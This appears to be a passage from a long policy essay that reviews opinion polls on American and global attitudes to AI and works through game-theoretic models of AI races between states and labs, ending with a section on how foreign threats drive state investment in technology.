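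Over the next six months, Americans repeatedly heard from AI company insiders and others that the technology could end all life on Earth, as *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes. Yet 53% expected more harm than good in September, about the same as in March, which does not fit a simple link between expecting large change and opposing AI. Perhaps a possible future catastrophe has little effect on how people judge AI in their daily lives. Views of its wider risks may have changed more. YouGov titled its write-up of a poll from 18–21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

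Distrust is common enough to explain part of any link between expecting harm from AI and opposing it. In September, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Party loyalty could have a similar effect. YouGov found that 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down, so dislike of Trump might lead a Democrat both to rate the risks higher and to want stricter limits, even if neither opinion depends on the other.

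### Superintelligence and a world without work

People polled about superintelligence have to imagine a much larger change than today's AI has caused. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, 64% wanted superhuman AI never to be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. AP-NORC also reported a figure of 64% a year later, but the match is a coincidence because its question was about speed.

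Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building such AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

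Between 19% and 58% of voters both oppose superintelligence and expect to lose control of it. The minimum is 19% because the totals for the two views, 58% and 61%, add up to 119%. The totals don't show where in that range the overlap falls, so they aren't enough to conclude that people oppose superintelligence because they expect to lose control of it.

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked just over 2,000 Americans about futures that AI companies would consider successful. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 65% opposed a world without work and 20% welcomed one. Majorities also viewed a future run by AI negatively (67%), opposed legal rights for AI (72%) and wanted humans to make all major decisions (68%).

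The number of people who would stop AI altogether depends on the alternatives.

| Pollster | Choice | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research | Push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Bryson Gillette | Oppose companies building superintelligent AI | 58% |
| Blue Rose Research | Have no superintelligent AI agents at all | 45% |
| Quinnipiac University | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% |
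| Quinnipiac University | Slow down | 47% |

Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, and slowing down was the most popular. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many people who would push Blue Rose's button might therefore accept a slowdown if they had that choice.

The 58% opposition to superintelligence is weak evidence that the scale of change increases opposition, because 53% of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their ordinary lives. The two figures come from different questions, so the five-point difference alone doesn't show an effect of scale. A better test would be to ask two similar groups the same question, one about AI slightly better than today's and the other about superintelligence.

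### Changing what people expect

In the three survey experiments reported in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022), the political scientist Baobao Zhang gave some American workers information about the present and future effects of automation on jobs. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their preferences on welfare, immigration or trade.

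Zhang found that telling workers about the role of machines in job losses did not make them less opposed to globalisation. Zhang had suspected that workers were blaming immigrants and foreign competitors for losses that machines had caused, which would fit Frey and Rahbari's observation that places with more robots turned towards Trump while the political response focused on trade. In later work with Anil Menon, Zhang varied how soon people expected very capable AI to arrive, and this had little effect on support for policies such as retraining and a basic income.

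These results suggest that people can come to expect greater disruption without wanting different policies. But Zhang mostly asked about policies that would help workers cope with automation. Someone might reject a basic income as too expensive and still want the government to restrict AI, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about opposition to the technology.

In three experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading headlines about catastrophic risks from AI made people more concerned about those risks. Their worry about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, did not fall, and these harms concerned them more than catastrophic risks throughout. Alarming news can therefore increase fear of AI, but more fear does not necessarily lead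 to more support for limits. Zhang's workers, for example, believed the warnings but kept their policy preferences.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned and challenged him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end.

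In the main question, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. The effect was strongest among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, of whom nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

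Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they cannot show how much the arguments themselves contributed. Some people may have given a higher number because they had just heard a speaker argue for one. The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate was about 50% before anyone spoke, whereas the median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The researchers' question did not mention companies being unimpeded, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

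The event offers even less evidence about people's views on policy. In the survey, agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. It had little room to rise, and someone can agree with that statement without supporting any particular law.

A clearer experiment would vary the size of the change separately from who benefits. Researchers could tell some participants that AI will raise output by a tenth and others that it will raise output tenfold. Within each group, half would read that ordinary wages will rise and half that they will fall. All participants would say how strictly the government should limit AI. If size matters by itself, then among people told that wages will rise, those told to expect tenfold growth should want stricter limits than those told to expect a tenth.

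### Large gains and large losses

People judge AI very differently depending on which part of life they have in mind. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) describes an April Fox News poll in which 63% of voters said AI hurt privacy and 13% said it helped, a gap of 50 points. The gap was 35 points for job creation, 15 for the national economy and only 5 for people's daily lives. CBS News found Americans optimistic about what AI could do for science but worried about jobs. A cure for a common cancer would be an enormous change, yet hardly anyone would oppose AI for providing it, so opposition must depend a great deal on whether people expect a change to be good or bad.

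Blue Rose's results seem to suggest that people also reject large changes for the better, and Teslo calls the results a rejection of "AI gone right". But Teslo also thinks that most people sense they would lose the leverage they get from their work and their place in institutions. If so, they are objecting to that loss, the same one that might make workers doubt a promise of compensation. Respondents could also assume that a world without work means living without wages, unless the pollster explains who would pay people's bills.

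People might still oppose large changes from AI partly because they prefer what is familiar. Someone sure of a generous income might not want to live without a job, or in a society where machines make the important decisions. Blue Rose's questions cannot separate this preference from fear of losing income or control.

The effect of a change's scale on public support is easier to see when people know what the change will cost them. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37% supported building a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if the data centre would add $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50.

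People therefore supported the data centre less when it would cost them more, but the first $5 a month reduced support by 14 points and the next $45 by only another 11. If attitudes to AI follow a similar pattern, whether people expect to lose anything may matter more than how much they expect to lose. The comparison is rough, because even $50 a month is much less than a wage, and someone may react quite differently if they expect to lose their home.

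### Why some countries are more excited

People seem to be less hostile to AI in countries where they expect more change from it, which suggests that expecting a large change doesn't always make people hostile. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a 32-country survey, reports that people in Asia and Latin America are more likely to say AI has more benefits than drawbacks and to be excited about products that use it, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to feel nervous. In a 28-country Ipsos survey from late 2021, people in China and several other emerging economies were also more likely than North Americans and most Europeans to expect AI to change their daily lives profoundly.

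A Gallup and Microsoft survey of 37 countries found a similar division. Positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in every country except the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In 25 countries, most adults who knew about AI said it would improve their daily lives. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell 2026) reports high levels of worry in Western countries, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West".

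Optimists elsewhere do not seem to assume that jobs are safe. A Pew survey that also covered 37 countries found widespread pessimism about both employment and inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Unless the two surveys covered very different countries, many people must expect AI to destroy jobs and still feel positive about it.

One explanation is that people welcome AI when they expect their economy to do well. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, which reports an earlier survey of 30 countries, found that excitement about AI seemed to be tied to economic outlook. Someone whose family has become much richer within a generation may associate new technology with rising income, and may expect to find other work if one job disappears. In 1830, labourers near English factory towns, who could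 also look for other work, rioted less over threshing machines. In rich countries where wages have grown slowly, people may see more to lose than to gain. More people there also do office work, much of which AI can already do.

The difference between Asia and the West may be smaller than it looks. Ipsos surveys people online, and in countries such as India and Indonesia its samples are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. Those are the people most likely to benefit from AI. This sampling bias cannot easily explain why the United States is more negative than other rich countries with similar internet access.

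Familiarity is a less convincing explanation. Gault reports that in Gallup's data, frequent AI users tend to trust AI more and worry about it less, but Diego-Rosell told him that Gallup does not know whether using AI makes people comfortable with it or people who already trust it use it more. Americans also use AI heavily but remain unusually negative about it. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, their use had increased while their opinion had worsened.

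Diego-Rosell also suggested that people living with a lot of stress and worry may bring those feelings to their judgment of AI. This is plausible for Palestinians during a war. If so, some of the hostility to AI in surveys is unrelated to what people expect from the technology.

### How much voters care

People can hold a strong opinion about AI and still vote on other issues. In the poll Jain describes, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, while 25% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but did not name AI as one of the two.

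Since 27% of voters expected AI to cause human extinction and 25% expected it without prioritising AI, about 2% both expected extinction and prioritised AI. That is around 7% of those who expected extinction. Another 4% of all voters prioritised AI, which is between 5% and 6% of the other 73%. Rounding makes both estimates uncertain, but expecting extinction seems to have made voters hardly any more likely to treat AI as a leading issue.

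Jain's title says that these voters "don't care", but the figures don't show that. Some may think extinction is likely but a century away. Others may doubt that any politician could prevent it, and so see little sense in choosing between candidates on that basis. A few may have called extinction likely without thinking much about it.

Support for regulation looks much stronger when people do not have to rank it against anything else. In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. A politician who votes against such standards would defy most voters, but few of them may care enough to vote for someone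 else. That would make legislators' help cheaper for a lobby to buy, as in Comin and Hobijn's model.

Local problems may matter more to voters than distant dangers. In the Politico poll, 29% said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern as AI improves, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. All three would be minor compared with extinction, but people see their electricity bills every month and know whom to blame for a new data centre.

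The public also seems less interested than many officials in the advantage of winning the AI race. Trump has resisted a slowdown because it might help China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about half of adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important that the government promote technological innovation, and slightly fewer thought the same about competing with China.

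## How high stakes drive or stop a race between rivals

A government that fears AI as much as its voters do may still speed up development because it fears a rival more. In models by economists and game theorists, this choice depends largely on how the winner's advantage compares with the loss all sides would share. This section starts with a country that has no rival, to show how much caution the danger alone would justify.

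### A country without rivals

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly a society should adopt a powerful technology that might be harmful. In their model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, it causes more harm than benefit wherever people use it, and some sectors that have switched cannot go back. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming.

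A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain this year exceeds its expected loss. The expected loss is the chance of a disaster this year, times the chance that the sector gets stuck, times the present value of everything it would lose from then on.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that harm rises in proportion to the technology's productivity, so faster growth greatly increases future losses. Suppose society discounts the future at 4% a year. A permanent loss that starts at 1 unit a year and grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 units (1 divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate). If the loss grows by 3.8% a year, its present value is 500 units. Waiting another year, by contrast, forgoes only that year's gain.

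In the main example, the new technology has a 20% chance of ever causing a disaster. If it does, half of the sectors using it would be stuck with it, and the harm would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Society should take about 40 years to adopt the new one fully if it improves by 2.6% a year, but almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. The formula also implies that society should start using the faster-growing technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, because it soon becomes much better than the old one. Full adoption still takes longer because the most dangerous sectors should switch much later.

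This result depends on the harm being large and growing with productivity. It also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people discover the dangers of AI mainly by using it, they learn less by waiting. The model works only if growth stays below the discount rate, so it cannot directly describe the 30% annual growth that Erdil and Besiroglu consider possible unless the discount rate is even higher.

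In this model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. A country in a race is in a similar position, since other countries would suffer much of the harm from its mistakes. Unlike the firms in the model, the country also has a reason to hurry because a rival might win.

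### A contest for a prize

Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth V and ignore any harm they might cause. In a standard economic model of contests, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. If one spends x and the other spends y, the first can expect

V · x/(x + y) − x

If one rival spends x and the other spends y to win a prize worth V, an extra unit of spending raises the first rival's expected winnings by V · y/(x + y)². It should keep spending until that gain falls to 1, the cost of the extra unit. The rivals are identical, so they spend the same amount, and setting x equal to y gives x = V/4.

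With a prize of 100, each side spends 25 and can expect a net gain of 25. Both would do better to spend nothing and toss a coin, which would give each 50 on average, but then either could win almost for certain by spending a little. Effort rises in proportion to the prize, so if the prize is 1,000, each side spends 250.

The prize is only the winner's advantage over the loser. If both sides will also receive 1,000 units of medical progress whoever wins, each still spends a quarter of the prize, because it would get the medical progress even if it lost. A technology that makes the whole world much richer but is easy to copy may cause less racing than one that brings modest gains but keeps the winner ahead for decades.

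### Adding a shared loss

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman added a risk of disaster to the contest. Most later work builds on their model. Teams differ in capability, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

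The model also includes *enmity*, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes as how bad a competitor considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team is equally happy for someone else to win, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If every team knows how capable the others are, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose a higher level, the second-place team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. With a lead of 0.3, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%.

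When enmity is at its highest, a disaster in the model can be no worse than a rival's victory, which may be why caution then does so badly. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) remove this limit in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models two states that can each either race towards superintelligence or pause to make it as safe as possible. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, but the paper includes all the formulas, so anyone can check the results.

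In the model, a safe win is worth 1. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. When W is 1, the winner takes everything. In a catastrophe, both sides lose C, measured relative to the value of a safe win. The safety level s is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe.

Racing also gives a state an effective lead of 1 − s over a rival that pauses. A state with a lead of Δ wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where σ (sigma) is the uncertainty, so a lead matters less when σ is larger. If two states are equally capable and σ is 0.1, a state that races while the other pauses has a lead of 0.15 and an 82% chance of winning. The table shows what either state can expect in this even race.

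| Rival's choice | Own choice | Chance of a safe win | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 50% | 0% |
| Pause | Race | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| Race | Pause | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Race | Race | 42.5% | 15% |

If W is 1, a safe loss has a value of zero, so only the last two columns matter. When the rival pauses, racing adds 19.5 percentage points to the chance of a safe win and 12.3 points to the chance of catastrophe. Pausing is then better once C reaches about 1.59, which is when a catastrophe is about 1.59 times as far below a safe loss as a safe win is above it.

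If a state pauses while its rival races, its chance of a safe victory falls by 24.3 percentage points, but the chance of a catastrophe falls by only 2.7 points, because the rival will probably win and cause one anyway. A state should therefore pause alone only if C is at least 8.86. With a winner's advantage of 0.5, these thresholds fall to 0.29 and 3.93.

Greater uncertainty also favours pausing, because extra speed is less likely to decide the outcome. If σ doubles to 0.2 and W is 1, the thresholds are 0.76 and 2.16. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ partly as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. But someone always wins in their formulas, so σ measures how much luck affects who wins.

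They name four situations that can result. The table gives the values of C that lead to each situation in the even race, and in a race where one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both states make the same choice. W is 1 in both races.

| Situation | What the states do | Even race | One state far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.59 | Below 1.35 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what they expect of each other | 1.59 to 8.86 | Does not occur |
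| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.86 | Above 3.56 |

A large lead makes the leader more cautious, because it can pause and still probably win. The laggard becomes more reckless, since cutting corners is its only realistic chance of winning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a laboratory game. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and they also responded to whether their opponent had played safe. The stakes were far lower than in a race between countries, but the result suggests that the laggard's behaviour does not depend on perfectly rational calculation.

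### Proportion matters more than size

Multiplying every payoff in the model by ten doesn't change whether a state races or pauses. Each state compares the expected values of racing and pausing, and whichever was better is still better when both values are ten times as large. So a technology that is ten times as important in every respect should not make states more or less likely to race.

Whether a state should pause depends on the ratio of the shared loss to the winner's advantage. This ratio is (1 + C) / W, where 1 + C is the gap between a safe win and a catastrophe, and W is the gap between a safe win and a safe loss. In the even race, a state should pause alongside its rival if the ratio is above 2.59, and pause alone if it is above 9.86. Both thresholds are the same for any W.

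The total gain can also favour caution if both sides share it. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −1. The ratio is 2, so both states race. If AI would also bring each state an extra benefit of 1 whoever wins, a safe win is worth 2 and a safe loss 1, while a catastrophe is still worth −1. The ratio rises to 3 and a mutual pause becomes possible, because a catastrophe would now destroy more while the gap between winning and losing is unchanged. Erdil and Besiroglu expect governments to find a very large gain hard to refuse. But a pause only postpones the gain, so if the delay is short, a larger gain also gives governments more reason to avoid a catastrophe that would destroy it.

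It is unclear whether the harm from losing the race or the harm from an accident grows faster as AI becomes more powerful. Once the winner could completely dominate the loser, further progress cannot make defeat much worse, but it can still make an accident worse. This suggests that superintelligence might give states a stronger reason to pause than a weaker military AI would.

However, the people who decide may not weigh these outcomes as their citizens would. A ruler who expects to be overthrown or killed after a rival's victory may see little difference between defeat and catastrophe. C is then close to zero and the ratio close to 1, so the ruler races. The wish to stay in power, which led rulers to block useful technology in Acemoglu and Robinson's account, would in this case lead a ruler to speed up a dangerous technology.

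### When the rival is already racing

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses a simpler game to show how danger can change the incentives in an arms race. Building weapons costs 1 unit, and a side that builds them alone takes everything the other owns, worth 10. Each side should therefore build, whether or not the other does. Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both sides lose everything. If the rival does not build, building now loses 1 unit on average and holding back loses nothing. If the rival does build, building loses 6 on average and holding back loses 10. Each side should now build only if its rival does.

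Each side's best strategy depends on the probability of destruction. Below 45%, each side should always build. Between 45% and 90%, each should copy the other. Above 90%, neither should ever build.

Extinction might be far worse than losing everything to a rival. If it counts as a loss of 50 units in Grace's game instead of 10, a side whose rival holds back should also hold back once the chance of destruction exceeds 15%, down from 45%. But the threshold for a side whose rival is building stays at 90%. That side faces the same chance of destruction whether or not it builds too, so the size of the loss doesn't affect its decision.

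Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds this effect in a more elaborate model, where two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task people can. A catastrophe would harm each player just as much whether it deployed first or second, so a bigger potential catastrophe does not slow the race. It only widens the range of conditions in which players deploy even though they expect a loss on average, which Tan calls the "suicide region". Tan also expects smaller disasters to fail as warnings, because they leave the prize for winning intact.

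This seems to contradict Roussel and colleagues, who find that a large enough shared loss makes both sides pause. The results differ because a shared loss deters a state only to the extent that the state's own restraint makes the loss less likely. In Tan's model, pausing alone achieves nothing. In the even race above, it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 12.3%, so the loss still matters, but C has to be very large to make a state pause.

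Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND. In their model, the first country to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra risk. A cautious country facing one that accelerates wins with probability x, which is less than half. A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c.

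If x is 0.18 and the difference between A and B is 100, the expected gain is 32. When c is below 32, the countries are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. When c is above 32, both can stay cautious, because neither has a reason to accelerate if the other doesn't. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too, however large c is.

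Tan proposes two ways out. One is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system bear a loss that its rivals do not, so that the loss no longer cancels out. The other is to share the prize, which reduces the winner's advantage. Liability could work between companies under one government, if enough of the world survives a disaster for courts to enforce it. States have no common court to impose liability, so sharing the prize looks more promising for them, though the loser would have to believe that the winner would share.

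### The argument over racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, so democracies had to build it before any authoritarian state did. He thought a treaty would be fragile because a country could gain so much by breaking it near the end of the race. He also argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to work on safety, whereas one level with its rival could not.

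The point about a comfortable lead is the most persuasive of these, and it fits the model of Roussel and colleagues. In that model, a state that is far ahead should pause alone once C reaches 1.35, compared with 8.86 in an even race. But the leader has to stop racing at the right moment, and its lead makes the laggard more reckless. Trying to build a lead may also just make the rival speed up, which would leave the two countries as far apart as before, with less time for safety.

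Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify a race are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give one state a decisive advantage, a rival about to lose would have good reason to attack first. They expect a race to increase the risks of war between great powers, loss of control of the AI, and damage to liberal democracy. They think the states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it could rely on the other to do the same.

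This argument is a strong reply to anyone who counts only the benefits of winning, but a weaker one to someone who accepts that the dangers exist and considers them small. The states are in a trust dilemma only if the shared loss is large compared with the winner's advantage. Otherwise they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and trust would not help.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether winning would be so decisive and argue that racing makes AI itself more dangerous. They start from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as researchers know how to control the most capable systems that exist, so safety research has to keep up with AI capabilities. AI systems can help with that research, but in a race, each generation has less time to do so before a more capable one replaces it. Researchers therefore know less about safety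 when AI reaches any given level of capability.

One could reply that safety research is most productive just before dangerous AI arrives, when the systems available for study most resemble the dangerous ones. Developers should then go quickly at first and slow down near the end. To do this, they would have to recognise the dangerous level before they pass it, and then stop when they are closest to the prize.

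Grace disputes that a state should necessarily speed up even if its rival is racing. In one of her numerical examples, a side that puts all its effort into safety gives up a 50% chance of winning, but half of its safety work also benefits the rival, who would otherwise have done none. The side still does best by working only on safety, because it is better off if the rival wins fairly safely than if it wins dangerously itself. Grace does not think her models are very good, and this one depends on the rival using the other side's research. The rival might well do so, since it does not want to lose control either. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace still holds that "going fast is not clearly good, even selfishly".

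RAND's newer model gives a more pessimistic picture of how the United States and China would behave without a shared danger. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other. The incentives worsen when Root adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option to strike first. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or loss of control. In this model too, fear of a shared loss can restrain rivals even though the benefits of cooperation are not enough to do so.

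### Two players and one round

Most of these models have two players, usually the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Roussel and colleagues reply that computing power and talent are concentrated in very few places. This is a fair defence of the two-player assumption for now, but they also expect that more players would leave less room for a pause.

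Companies within one country race too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. If one rule set the pace for all three in their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

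These figures do not predict how real labs will behave, because Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and then adjusts how strongly the labs respond to the prize until they race at that speed. The comparison of motives is more informative. A lab that is slightly impatient and counts only its own third of the danger would accept a month's delay if this lowered the accumulated risk by 0.75 points. At racing speed, a month's delay would lower it by 8.3 points, yet the labs in the model still refuse. Impatience and indifference to others therefore cannot fully explain the race, and the prize has to account for the rest.

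Gan also finds that a lab achieves little by slowing down alone, because its rivals slow only part of the way. If every lab instead published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Removing the winner's advantage can therefore end a race without a limit on speed, though such complete openness is unlikely in practice and would also help foreign rivals.

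Governments are not unified players either. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a president who faces an election within four years may care more about growth before the vote than about a catastrophe that might come later. Their model also has only one round, whereas real states can watch each other and change course.

Repeated rounds often help rivals cooperate, because each can punish the other for cheating. AGI limits this, since whoever develops it first may end the game before the other side can respond. Abraham and colleagues therefore model two countries that choose their pace each round until AGI arrives. In one example, accelerating is worth 10 units more than caution in the round when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round, both countries can stay cautious as long as caution is worth about 1.1 units more than accelerating in each round before then. If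 the chance is 50%, caution has to be worth 10 units more.

Belief that AGI is near can therefore break up an agreement that would otherwise last. This would matter a lot if Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will probably take over AI research in 2027. But if the danger already outweighs the winner's advantage, the same belief strengthens the agreement, because a country that broke it would soon suffer the consequences.

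### How likely catastrophe is

Roussel and colleagues base their 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers. The typical researcher put the chance of extinction at around 5%, while between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. But the model depends on how much more dangerous a race would be than a pause, which the surveys did not measure, so the 15% is better read as an illustration than as an estimate.

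The conclusions change considerably with different figures. In the table, only the risk varies. The race is still even, the winner's advantage is still 1, and racing still brings the same gain in speed.

| Risk if a racing state wins | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.77 | 32.1 |
| 15% | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 30% | 0.29 | 3.06 |

Consider a state that thinks the gap between defeat and catastrophe is five times the gap between victory and defeat. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, it should race even if its rival has paused. If it puts the chance at 15%, it should pause when its rival does. Two governments with the same values could therefore choose opposite policies only because they listen to experts who estimate the risk differently.

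The model may also overstate the benefits of pausing. In it, a pause removes all danger and delays none of the benefits of AI, since one of the two states still ends up with safe superintelligence. But if nobody learns how to control superintelligence during the pause, the danger will remain afterwards. People whom AI would have cured will also die during the pause, and the payoffs don't include those deaths.

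### Beliefs and verification

Each state acts on its own estimate of the loss, which may differ from its rival's. In the even race with a 15% risk, a state that puts C at 10 will pause whatever its rival does. If the rival puts C at 3, it will also pause, because it knows the first state has paused. But if the rival puts C at 1, it will race and probably win. The more cautious state therefore only needs to persuade its rival to fear the loss enough not to exploit a pause, even if the rival remains less afraid.

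Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly recognise the danger. They cite public statements by researchers, opinion polls, new AI safety institutes and Biden's executive order, which Trump later revoked. The polls are better evidence about voters than about the officials who would have to agree to a pause.

Even states that agree about the danger need some confidence in each other. If C is 2 in the even race, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to pause too. If C is 5, a 20% chance is enough. A larger shared loss therefore makes an agreement possible with much less trust.

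Inspection could raise that confidence only if inspectors can tell whether a state has really stopped. Gan describes work by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which two firms find it harder to keep to a moderate pace when they can hide their systems' capabilities. Racing also encourages secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes, so states that have been racing for longer may find it harder to check on each other. Leaders may also refuse to cooperate before anyone attempts inspection. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety in October 2026, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

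## How foreign threats turn into state investment

The race models treat each state as a single decision-maker, but a government that wants to race must find the money and deal with people at home who would lose from the technology or dislike paying for it. A foreign threat may make both easier. Political scientists have tested this on two centuries of data, and the records of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme show in more detail how officials overcame opposition.

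### Creative insecurity

In *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?*, political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor (2018) lists 20 countries, including Italy, India and Brazil, that have been strong democracies for decades without becoming leading innovators. Democracy is one of the domestic institutions, along with free markets and patent law, that people usually cite to explain why some countries innovate much more than others.

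Taylor's theory, *creative insecurity*, is that governments back new technology when they fear threats from abroad more than tensions at home. Innovation creates losers, and in a remark that Georgia Tech republished, Taylor says they "resort to politics to slow innovation". A government without serious enemies can give in to these losers, but one that fears invasion, or depends on imported food and fuel, has more to lose by falling behind in technology. New technology can help it make its own weapons, earn foreign currency for essential imports, or produce substitutes for those imports.

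Taylor judges whether external or domestic threats dominate in a country by comparing its recent foreign conflicts and its food and energy imports with its strikes, inequality and civil war. Countries under greater external threat innovated more between 1975 and 1995, but the correlations in Taylor's chart do not exceed 0.35, so threat would account for at most about 12% of the differences in innovation between countries.

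The countries that caught up fastest after 1970 were Finland, Israel, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, and several had a dangerous neighbour. Israel, South Korea and Taiwan also had close ties to the United States, which gave them military help, a market for their exports and places at its universities. Taylor himself considers such foreign networks essential to innovation. If the threat helped mainly by producing an alliance with a rich country, a threatened country without one might gain little.

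Later studies partly support the theory. Brummer (2022), in *Innovation and Threats*, found that countries facing greater threats innovated more, including in advanced military technology. But Aum and Wang (2024), in *Insecurity and Ambition*, found that China also raised research spending as a share of its economy when foreign threats were declining and its internal security was stable. They suggest that China was pursuing power and influence abroad as well as defending itself. In terms of the race models, a large advantage for the winner can motivate even a government that does not feel threatened.

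### Two centuries of new technology

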